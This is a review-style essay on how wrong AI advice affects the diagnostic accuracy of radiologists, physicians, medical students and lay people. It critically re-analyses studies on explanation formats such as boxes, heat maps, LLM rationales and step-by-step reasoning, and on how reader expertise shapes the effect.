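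Speed is weak evidence that physicians skipped verification, though, because a box also makes checking faster, as the heat maps probably did for the factory workers with their reference pictures. The accuracy figures also don't fit well with the idea that boxes only made physicians more willing to agree. In that case, the signal detection model predicts that correct diagnoses after wrong advice would have dropped from 26% with prototypes to about 15% with boxes. The actual figure was 24%. The calculation is rough, because the stricter scoring undercounts rejections, but it leaves open the possibility that boxes also helped some physicians judge the advice.

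When the AI's advice was right, internal and emergency physicians did better with a box than with a prototype only if the AI displayed high confidence, while radiologists did so only if it displayed low confidence. The researchers suggest that non-experts are easily swayed by a box shown with high confidence, and that experts are particularly sceptical of a prototype shown with low confidence. But the researchers also made the boxes tighter and the prototypes more typical whenever the displayed confidence was high, so the physicians may have been responding to the quality of the explanation instead of the displayed confidence.

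As in 2021, radiologists were better than other physicians at judging the quality of the advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated right advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, compared with 0.39 points among the other physicians. The type of explanation changed physicians' accuracy but had no significant effect on these ratings or on their confidence. People apparently don't notice how much a box influences them, so asking auditors whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for testing them with wrong advice.

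The three experiments involved about 700 doctors but only eight patients. They used different doctors but shared cases, so if one of the eight wrong diagnoses was unusually convincing, it would affect the results every time. Results varied widely between cases: in the 2024 experiment, physicians given wrong advice still made the correct diagnosis in 53% of readings of one pneumonia but only 14% of readings of the broken rib. Even after right advice, they diagnosed the broken rib correctly just 54% of the time. The 2021 statistical analysis allowed for differences between doctors but not between cases, which makes its results look more general than they are.

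None of the three had an unaided control either. The physicians in 2024 looked at each X-ray before the advice appeared but didn't enter a diagnosis then, so nobody knows which of them changed their minds.

### Mammograms

Radiologists also differ in experience. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, using suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

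| Experience | Correct after right suggestion | Correct after wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced group had read mammograms for an average of five months, the moderately experienced for 13 months and the very experienced for almost 11 years. The groups performed similarly when the suggestions were right, and experience made a noticeable difference only when they were wrong.

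Inexperienced radiologists departed from right suggestions about 20% of the time and corrected wrong ones about 20% of the time, which gives a d' of zero. The d' was 0.2 for moderately experienced radiologists and 0.8 for very experienced ones. These are minimum values, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong category but chose another wrong one got no credit. Still, the inexperienced radiologists' final answers showed very little sign that they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

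There were only five very experienced readers, and eleven in each of the other groups. The standard error for the five is about four percentage points, so their true average could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-thirties to the high fifties. Even the bottom of that range is above the other groups' averages. Readers with 13 months of experience did scarcely better than those with five months. This suggests that resistance to wrong advice takes a long time to develop, though readers who stay in the field for a decade may also differ in other ways.

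Experience protected radiologists most clearly against AI suggestions that were too alarming. When the AI's suggested category was too high, inexperienced readers had an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues cannot show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because it included no readings without AI. If the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult, changing a suggestion from right to wrong lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points for inexperienced readers and 37 for very experienced ones. Each gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The less experienced readers were probably both helped more and harmed more.

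Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the error rate, 12 in 40, was far above that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. It isn't clear in which direction these conditions biased the result. Frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, so readers might be less alert to the errors of a tool that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

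### Comparing the same readers with and without AI

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, did include an unaided reading. Their radiologists looked at 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They did this four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then once with each of three versions of a sham AI. All three versions were wrong about the same 12 patients, labelling four cancers "normal" and eight healthy X-rays "abnormal". The table shows the error rates on those patients.

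| | Cancers missed (AI result: normal) | Unnecessary scans recommended (AI result: abnormal) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around abnormal areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

These radiologists had almost never missed the four cancers when reading on their own. After a wrong "normal" result, they missed between a fifth and a third of them. The wrong advice very likely caused the extra misses, because the same people had recognised the same cancers before.

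The baseline in the other column is much worse because the radiologists already wanted a scan for half of the healthy patients. When that share rose to 86%, most of the remaining right answers were lost. If nobody moved from a wrong answer to a right one, radiologists kept about 69% of their right answers when the AI missed a cancer and 29% when it raised an unnecessary concern. Some radiologists may have agreed with the AI because a follow-up scan seemed an easy precaution, even though they still doubted that there was anything to find.

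Keeping the AI's result on record also increased unnecessary scans, from 80.5% to 86.0%. The image, the advice and the radiologists' knowledge were the same in both conditions. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with the AI feels riskier when there is a record of it, a problem that more training in radiology would not fix.

Bernstein and colleagues found that a box reduced missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%, but this finding is less helpful than it sounds. The box appeared only when the AI's result was "abnormal", so these cancers, which the AI had missed, had no box. Bernstein and colleagues propose that boxes on other X-rays saved radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the X-rays without boxes. That may be true, but familiarity with the images could also explain the drop, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the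 same 90 images for the fourth time. With five radiologists and four cancers in the analysis, the difference is also only two or three decisions out of 20.

Missed findings are particularly hard to catch by reading an AI's explanations. An expert can examine and reject a box around a healthy area, but when the AI's answer is "normal", there is often nothing to examine, and the expert has to search the image as if there were no AI. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. This gave them less chance to apply their knowledge of what a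 tumour looks like.

Neither experiment compared experts with novices. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did, using nine readers who looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI. The AI marked false aneurysms on some scans. When readers first rated these scans without AI, between 60% and 63% of the ratings were clean at each level of experience. When they saw the false marks, that share fell to 23% among inexperienced readers and 47% among moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

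This result favours experience more strongly than any other in these experiments, though oddly the veterans had no advantage before they saw the AI's marks. They may have looked closely at what the AI had marked and recognised harmless variations in anatomy, or they may have paid little attention to the AI. Ratings of false marks alone can't distinguish these explanations, and each group contributed only 30 such ratings.

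*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond et al., 2025) compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also report on them. The participants looked for injuries and other abnormalities in arms and hands, first alone, then with a heat map, and finally with the AI's answer and its confidence. The AI was a real model that got only 12 of the 21 examinations right.

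| | Alone | After heat map | After answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Qualified, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |

Wrong AI feedback lowered students' scores by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' scores by 4.3. Students said the AI's answer had changed their minds in 33% of responses, compared with 19% for the radiographers. But when the AI was right, students gained slightly less than the radiographers did.

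The evidence that the groups differed in harm is weaker than the evidence that they differed in changing their minds. The first answers were about single images and the final ones about whole examinations, so the columns are not quite comparable. Counting decisions directly, instead of averaging over examinations, reduces the losses to 6.4 points for students and 4.1 for qualified radiographers. The overall difference in accuracy between the groups was not significant. Many participants read the X-rays on their phones, which may be why even the qualified ones were right only 57% of the time on their own, when guessing would give about 50%. These conditions left little room for professional knowledge to improve the results.

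### Explanations and bare answers

Most of these experiments showed everyone some kind of explanation, so they can't be neatly divided into those that showed an explanation and those that showed only an answer. Even the mammography experiment is not a clean test of answers alone, because pictures of its interface in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, include a heat map that could be turned off.

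| Experiment | What came with the answer | Same images read without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays, 2021 | Written findings | No |
| Chest X-rays, 2023 | Written findings, with or without arrows | No |
| Chest X-rays, 2024 | Written findings and a box or prototype | Seen first, but no answer recorded |
| Mammograms, 27 radiologists | Optional heat map | No |
| Chest X-rays, lung cancer | Nothing, or a box on abnormal results | Yes |
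| Arms and hands | Heat map before the answer, then confidence | Yes |

Only the lung cancer experiment compared wrong answers with and without an explanation on the image, and the order of the sessions spoils that comparison. In the radiography experiment, a heat map shown before any answer slightly lowered accuracy in both groups when the AI was wrong, and among students also when the AI was right. These studies are therefore decent evidence about wrong advice in general, but weak evidence that the explanation itself misleads people or protects them from error.

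### What experience buys

In every comparison, the more experienced readers resisted wrong advice better than the less experienced ones, and where the figures allow a check, they also rejected less of the right advice. This was true of radiologists compared with other physicians. Qualified radiographers ended up rejecting 64% of wrong answers and 35% of right ones, compared with 49% and 43% for students. The tutors and endoscopists in the earlier experiments were different, because their expertise either made them readier to object or gave them no visible advantage. When the gap in training is large and concerns the exact task, knowledge seems to help readers tell wrong advice from right, and not just change how readily they object.

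Experts are far from immune to wrong advice. Radiologists accepted half of the wrong diagnoses on chest X-rays, and mammography readers with a decade of practice chose the wrong category more than half the time when given a misleading suggestion. An organisation that relies on such people to catch a model's errors should expect many to get through, even when the errors concern their everyday work.

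Confidence may account for part of the advantage. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the inexperienced mammography readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten. It is reasonable for a reader with those beliefs to follow the AI, and they will probably assume that any mismatch they spot is their own mistake. Greater confidence would help them tell correct advice from wrong advice only if they already have some knowledge they aren't acting on.

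Experience with a particular AI is different from knowledge of radiology. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists who use AI for chest X-rays described checking some findings more carefully because "we learn where it often gets things wrong". A newcomer to radiology could learn some of this quickly, and a veteran who has never used the tool would have to learn it too. Doctors in the chest X-ray experiments could not, because the wrong advice was assigned to cases at random, so the errors had no pattern, and each doctor saw only two of them.

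## Persuasive written reasoning in radiology

In most of the radiology experiments above, wrong advice came as a diagnosis with a few findings, a box or a heat map. Doctors also increasingly consult large language models (LLMs), which can write several paragraphs arguing that a patient has one disease rather than another.

A written rationale supplies the argument that a reader would have to construct from a heat map. It often gives reasons for ruling out the alternatives as well, so the reader only has to agree.

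Style is also a poor guide to whether a rationale is right. A medical student who doesn't understand a scan will often hesitate or misuse a term, so people have some reason to treat fluency as a sign of knowledge. But an LLM learns to produce plausible text, and it can write as fluently about the wrong disease as about the right one.

However, a written rationale contains more claims than a heat map, so a knowledgeable reader has more to object to. Of the four steps from flaw to rejection, text may make a flaw more likely to show but readers less likely to check for it or act on it. Which effect is larger probably depends on the reader.

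### Text and heat maps on the same X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heat maps with written rationales. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. Twenty suggestions came with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a rationale and 20 with both. Participants thought they were using four different AIs, but the same classifier made every suggestion, and 70% were right.

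Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, participants who had only the rationale were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with only the heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Across all cases, participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave only a rationale, and 63.8% of the time on average in the other conditions.

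These results make sense if text mainly made people more willing to agree. If overall accuracy stayed exactly the same, the 3.5-point rise in agreement would mean that agreement rose by about 5.8 points for wrong suggestions and 2.5 points for right ones. These effects would cancel out because there were more right suggestions than wrong ones. The same shifts would raise accuracy by about 1.7 points with an AI that was right 90% of the time, and lower it by about as much with one that was right half the time. A hospital could therefore see better average results after adding rationales to a good model, even though its doctors were catching fewer of the model's errors.

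Participants liked the rationales best and the heat maps least. They ranked the AI with heat maps below the one that gave no explanation and estimated that it was 17% less accurate than the AI with rationales. As with the boxes on X-rays, people's opinion of an explanation is not a good measure of whether it helps them catch errors. Participants also spent no longer on incorrect explanations than on correct ones.

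Somewhat surprisingly, adding a heat map, the least popular format, removed the problem with text. The map may give readers something to compare with the rationale. If the text describes a shadow in the left lung and the map colours the right, a reader can see the conflict without much knowledge of radiology. Kayser and colleagues didn't test this mechanism, but they found that when participants correctly disagreed with the AI, the participants rated less correct heat maps as more useful. There was no such pattern for rationales.

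The rationales in this experiment were much shorter than those LLMs typically write today. Kayser and colleagues trained their model on explanations from real radiology reports, so it also copied how radiologists express uncertainty. Current LLMs can make a longer and more complete case for the same mistake, which could make the effect larger.

### Good reasons for a wrong answer

Kayser and colleagues also asked three expert radiologists to rate the correctness of each explanation separately from the AI's answer. If the answer was wrong, the radiologists rated how well the explanation picked out findings that would be relevant to the suggested disease. An explanation could therefore score highly by describing real features of the X-ray, even though the patient had something else. Splitting the explanations into a less correct and a more correct half gives four combinations, for which the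 paper has these names and examples:

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI wrong | Revealing: the AI suggests a partly collapsed lung, and the poor explanation helps readers see the mistake | Misleading: the AI suggests bleeding in the lungs, and the good explanation draws readers into agreeing |
| AI right | Confusing: the AI correctly suggests that the patient has inhaled food or fluid, but the poor explanation puts readers off | Convincing: the AI correctly suggests pneumonia, and the good explanation helps readers agree |

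In the misleading cases, people who saw a rationale were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw no explanation. Improving the factual accuracy of a model's explanations could therefore make its remaining wrong answers harder to catch.

In the confusing cases, where the AI was right but its explanation was poor, readers did better with text rationales than with heat maps (by 6.6 points) or with both together (by 5.7 points). This was probably because they were more willing to accept a poor explanation in words, not because they understood the cases better. When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the answer, readers did best with text and heat maps together, 7.1 points better than with text alone and 4.5 points better than with heat maps alone.

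Some of the differences between formats were no longer significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of the combination in the matching cases remained significant. The three radiologists also agreed only moderately about which findings were present (pairwise kappa scores of 0.45 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so some of the "wrong" suggestions may have been defensible.

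Misleading explanations are hard to audit because each statement may accurately describe the image. The auditor has to know that the same findings occur in another disease and judge which disease fits better. The melanoma rationale in the dermatology study was misleading in this way.

A team at Seoul National University Hospital found a similar problem with LLMs and published its results in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, they first chose from a list of possible diagnoses without help, then chose again with an LLM's suggestion and rationale.

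According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, higher-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). At those ratios, a reader who would otherwise reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones would reject about 16% and accept about 42%.

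The ratios also suggest that better rationales made readers somewhat worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, not just more likely to agree. Whatever rates a reader starts from, the odds of rejecting a wrong suggestion, relative to the odds of rejecting a right one, fall by about a quarter (1 / (1.71 × 0.79) ≈ 0.74). This conclusion is tentative because it rests on ten readers.

In one of the team's examples, a 50-year-old woman with a lump in the front of her chest wall had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The LLM instead suggested synovial sarcoma and gave a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality. The rationale described a well-defined nodule that spanned the pleura and the space between the ribs and took up contrast dye strongly and unevenly. Four of the five readers who saw this suggestion accepted it.

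Another patient, a 61-year-old man with diabetes, had mucormycosis, a fungal infection. The LLM diagnosed it correctly, citing a characteristic ring-shaped sign on CT and fast-growing cavities. Three of five readers had chosen the wrong diagnosis on their own, but all five chose the right one after reading this rationale, which scored 5 out of 5.

The writing may not explain the results in the two cases, because the team did not assign good and bad rationales to the same cases at random. A good argument for a wrong diagnosis is probably easier to write when that diagnosis actually resembles the right one, and readers would find such a case difficult with or without the argument. Some of the four may even have chosen synovial sarcoma before they saw the LLM's answer. To isolate the effect of the prose, an experiment would have to attach a strong rationale and a weak one to the same wrong answer.

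### Where expertise helped

In the Seoul study, greater expertise lowered readers' acceptance of wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), as did confidence in their own diagnosis, though by less (odds ratio 0.80). For the invented reader above, whose acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 30% to 42% with better rationales, greater expertise would lower it to about 28%. The two effects nearly cancel here, but this comparison is rough because the size of each odds ratio depends on the scales used for quality and expertise.

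As well as making readers sceptical, expertise apparently raised the odds of what the team called adequate interaction between reader and LLM (odds ratio 2.06, as reported by AuntMinnie). The LLM's expressed confidence also raised those odds (odds ratio 3.82), though less among experts. RT Medical attributes this difference to experts using the LLM's output as a counterpoint to their own hypothesis. The study had only ten readers, so one or two unusually good or bad ones could account for much of the difference between expertise levels.

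The team used two versions of the LLM assistance. In one, GPT-5 received clinical information and radiologists' written descriptions of the images, and was right in 76% of cases. In the other, GPT-4o received the same clinical information and the images themselves, and was right in 27%. AuntMinnie's summary credits the descriptions with raising accuracy from 27% to 76%, but the two versions also used different models, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the descriptions.

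GPT-5 scored highly partly because radiologists had already looked at the scans and picked out the key findings. A less skilled user might describe a scan less well and get a worse answer. OC Academy summarises another chest imaging experiment, by Song and colleagues, in which expert radiologists gave an LLM clearer, more detailed descriptions and got more accurate lists of possible diagnoses. A non-expert who describes scans to a model may therefore get more wrong suggestions and be less able to reject them.

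The two versions probably also produced different kinds of flaws. GPT-4o had to interpret the images itself and could describe things that weren't there, which a reader can check by looking at the images. When GPT-5 reached the wrong diagnosis from an accurate description, the mistake was more likely to be in the inference, and a reader needs to know about the competing diseases to catch it.

Knowledge of a field can also help people spot an invented fact. The Japanese news article *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用* (山下, 2026) describes an experiment by Le Guellec and colleagues in which 41 doctors interpreted brain MRI scans with help from an LLM. The researchers had secretly instructed the LLM to suggest "neurocadmiumatosis", a disease that doesn't exist, as the most likely diagnosis. Of the 26 doctors with six months or less of neuroradiology training, 18 included the disease among their own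 possible diagnoses, while none of the 15 with more training did.

This is an unusually clear effect of expertise, though with 15 doctors the true rate among the better trained could still be as high as one in five. An inexperienced doctor sees unfamiliar names of real diseases all the time and has little reason to question this one, but a doctor who knows the field will find it odd never to have heard of the leading diagnosis. Synovial sarcoma is a real disease that can occur in the chest, so it doesn't offer that clue.

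Of the 18 less experienced doctors who listed the invented disease, neurocadmiumatosis, 15 still ranked the correct diagnosis first and the invented one second or third. The 18 had a median confidence of 37% in neurocadmiumatosis, compared with 80% in their first choice. The LLM's help improved accuracy by about the same amount whether or not a doctor had accepted the invented disease. Many of these doctors may have included it as a precaution, which is a milder failure than diagnosing it.

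Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't seem to be enough to catch its errors, since a doctor can know that an LLM makes fluent mistakes without knowing which of its statements are wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases, none specifically about radiology, and could consult ChatGPT. The physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

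### Step-by-step reasoning

LLM developers and researchers often hope that a model will be easier to check if it sets out its reasoning in steps. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed each diagnosis in their own words. The study collected 2,020 assessments in total.

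Some radiologists worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Compared with no AI, the step-by-step format raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. The short answer raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was significant.

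Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists to identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model make that doubtful:

| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases the model got right (first answer on the list) | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Followed right answer, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
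| Followed right answer, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed wrong answer, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Followed wrong answer, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the answer and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model about equally often whether it gave a short answer (28%, consistent with 34 of 120 wrong answers) or step-by-step reasoning (30%, consistent with 28 of 92). The steps appear to expose errors better only when compared with the list, and that difference seems to be because the list led radiologists to follow more wrong answers.

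GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning made radiologists more likely to follow its right answers, mainly when the explanation was incorrect. GPT-4 also got one more case right when it reasoned in steps than when it gave a short answer. The step-by-step group outscored the short-answer group by 7.2 points, and that case could account for up to about 4.5 of them if nobody would have diagnosed it correctly after the wrong short answer. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for the steps after adjusting for whether the model's answers and explanations were correct, so better advice probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

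They also separately analyzed the cases where the correctness of the answer and the explanation was the same in all three formats. The step-by-step group was right 94.0% of the time, the list group 95.8% and the short-answer group 89.6%, with no significant advantage for the steps. Accuracy without AI was 77.6%. The percentages are consistent with a comparison of only eight cases. Scores this high also suggest that the model was right about all eight, and if so, the comparison doesn't test whether radiologists can catch its errors.

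The steps may still have helped radiologists catch errors. The model made different mistakes in different formats, and the four cases it got wrong with step-by-step reasoning may have been harder for radiologists too. If so, equal rates of following wrong answers could hide some benefit. The "short answer" also averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief explanation, compared with 189 words for the steps, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of short and long text than of text and no text.

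The harm from the list is easier to see. It is also rather unexpected, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first answer was wrong, the right diagnosis was elsewhere on the list. Radiologists still followed the wrong first answer most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage people from thinking of others. The list also gave reasons why the lower-ranked diagnoses were less likely, and these may have persuaded some radiologists to reject the right answer.

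All the participants were radiologists, so the experiment can't show how these formats affect people without that training. The steps helped radiologists with more than 12 years in the field about as much as those with less. Knowledge may matter more for reading the steps critically than for giving a final diagnosis, which was all the radiologists had to do.

In one case, a 59-year-old woman had a mass in her blind right eye and signs of cancer in her liver and spine. The model's step-by-step answer correctly diagnosed melanoma that had spread from the eye. One step, headed "Pathological Confirmation", described the removal of the eye to relieve symptoms and obtain tissue. But the case description included no result from that tissue, so pathology had not confirmed the diagnosis. A radiologist who noticed this and one who skipped the step would both have typed "melanoma" and received the same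 score.

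## Skin diagnosis by lay people, medical students and doctors

The readers in the radiology experiments all had some medical training. Researchers can also test skin diagnosis realistically on people with no training, because anyone can photograph a mole and ask an AI about it. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (Xu et al., Nature Medicine, August 2026) tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. The melanoma rationale about the lopsided mole came from this study. The figures below are from its December 2025 preprint, which includes the full statistical tables.

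Every participant saw 12 photographs and an AI's suggested diagnosis for each. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of eight groups. Depending on the group, the suggestion came with only the AI's confidence, a heat map, three similar images with the same label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V. The groups also differed in whether people answered before or after seeing the suggestion.

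### Lay people and moles

The lay people had to decide whether each mole was a melanoma or harmless. They first learned the ABCDE checklist of signs such as asymmetry, an irregular border and several colours, and tried two practice questions. The AI classified ten of the twelve moles correctly.

Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help. Copying the AI every time would have scored 83.3%. Nearly all the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points. On melanomas it rose by a non-significant 0.5 points. Lay people seem to have called too many harmless moles cancer at first, and the AI's labels corrected some of these errors.

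The table shows how many points accuracy changed after people saw the AI's label.

| What came with the label | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 moles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the best average because most of the AI's labels were right. Compared with a bare label, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects held for a less accurate AI, the bare label would be better when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

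The evidence for that extra harm is weaker than the table suggests. Only people who answered before seeing the AI's label gave an unaided answer to compare with. There were roughly 80 of them per format, and each saw two wrong labels, so a difference of 6.5 points is about ten decisions. After adjustment for age, gender and other characteristics, the difference was 6.2 points and not significant (p = 0.108).

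A test that combines the gains and losses gives a firmer result. With written explanations, the change in accuracy was 34.5 points better when the AI was right than when it was wrong. With only a label, this gap was 23.2 points, and the difference between the two gaps was significant (p = 0.032). The main text of the preprint gives 4.8 points for this comparison, but that matches only the difference in gains when the AI was right. Written explanations therefore probably made lay people follow the AI more in general, but it's less certain how much more they lowered accuracy than a label did when the AI was wrong.

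In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that a wrong model hurt performance more than a right one helped. We would expect this even from people with some ability to spot errors, because people who are usually right have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Suppose lay people without help were right about 70% of the moles, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Someone who always followed the AI would then gain 30 points when it was right and lose 70 when it was wrong. The people with written explanations gained 13.4 of those 30 points (45%) and lost 21.1 of those 70 (30%), so they moved towards the AI less readily when it was wrong. But if the moles that the AI got wrong were also harder for people, and they were right about only half of them without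 help, they would have lost 21.1 of 50 points (42%), which would mean they could barely tell good advice from bad.

Good explanations did not protect lay people from the AI's errors either. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people gained about 9 points more from text than from similar images, and 11 more than from heat maps. When the AI was wrong but the explanation was good, they lost 12 points more with text than with a heat map. Good explanations of wrong labels can mislead people in the same way as the misleading rationales that doctors read with chest X-rays.

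Lay people found the text so hard to question partly because of the instructions given to GPT-4V. Xu and colleagues supplied the label and asked the model for the reasons behind it according to the ABCDE rule. They told it to list only criteria it was certain of and to say nothing else, which left no room for evidence against the label. They acknowledge that this prompt may have made the text sound more confident.

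Having learned the same checklist minutes earlier, the participants could see from the photograph that the text was roughly true, so the little they knew supported the wrong answer.

When the AI was wrong, lay people's confidence was also a worse guide to their accuracy with written explanations than with the other formats.

Personal experience of skin disease was apparently no substitute for training. Lay people who had it were no more accurate than the others, and there is no sign that it helped them catch errors. In one analysis, they were 13.5 points more likely to be "deferential", which the researchers defined for lay people as getting both wrongly labelled moles wrong. That difference may not be real, because it shrank to a non-significant 4.7 points in an analysis that included people who saw the AI's label first.

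### Physicians who could rarely name the disease

The primary care physicians had a much harder task. They looked at photographs of rashes and other conditions with no patient history, and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Most of the cases were atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears up by itself), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer that can resemble eczema).

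Wrong suggestions changed the accuracy of the physicians' first diagnosis by at most about two percentage points, whichever format they saw. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a "firewall" against bad advice. But the physicians' baseline accuracy was only 11.5%, so it had little room to fall. The roughly 19 who answered alone and then saw written explanations would have had only five or six right answers in total that wrong advice could change.

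The physicians may well have resisted the AI's wrong suggestions, but they also resisted many correct ones, which makes the claim of protection even harder to accept. The AI suggested the right disease in about 79% of cases. With its help, the physicians put the right disease first in 33.0% of cases and in their top three in 59.6%. Even if all these successes came in cases where the AI was right, the physicians put its correct suggestion first at most 42% of the time and left it out of their top three at least about a quarter of the time.

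First-choice accuracy also misses some of the influence of wrong advice. Accuracy rose by 43.5 points for the top three diagnoses but by only 21.5 for the first, which suggests that many physicians kept their own first choice and added the AI's below it. A physician who did this with a wrong suggestion would lose no first-choice accuracy. Most of the inexperienced doctors who listed the invented disease in the brain MRI experiment did something similar.

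In Zewe's article, lead author Orson Xu attributes the physicians' resilience to a clinician "already [having] a diagnosis in mind" when reading the explanation. His account does not fit these physicians well, because their first diagnosis was wrong in almost nine cases out of ten. A mismatch between that diagnosis and the AI's was therefore weak evidence that the AI was wrong. Checking advice against a mistaken diagnosis would explain why the physicians rejected many good suggestions.

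Primary care physicians are task non-experts in skin diagnosis, as the term was used for the radiology experiments. The study included no group of dermatologists, who might have had enough right answers on their own for wrong advice to affect their accuracy.

Written explanations helped physicians least, adding 17.7 points to the accuracy of their first diagnosis, compared with 25.8 for a bare label. On average, clinicians did best with only a prediction, as Zewe reports, but the difference was not statistically significant and could be chance. Written explanations also appeared to make physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI.

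The AI was also more accurate in the experiment than on the full test data, because the researchers chose images so that it would be right about 79% of the time. On the full data, its balanced accuracy was 48% for the four main diseases and 14% across the 30 others. Physicians using the model on ordinary patients would see far more wrong suggestions than they did in the study.

### Medical students on the same task

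Comparing physicians with lay people cannot show the effect of expertise, because the two groups did different tasks. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. Students relied on the AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and were more often deferential. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 points lower among people who said they knew more about skin disease.

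In this study, participants counted as deferential if they gave no right answers when the AI was wrong, even if they neither adopted the AI's answer nor changed their own. If the AI made two or three wrong suggestions, a physician who ignored it completely and named the right disease 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of getting all those cases wrong and being counted as deferential.

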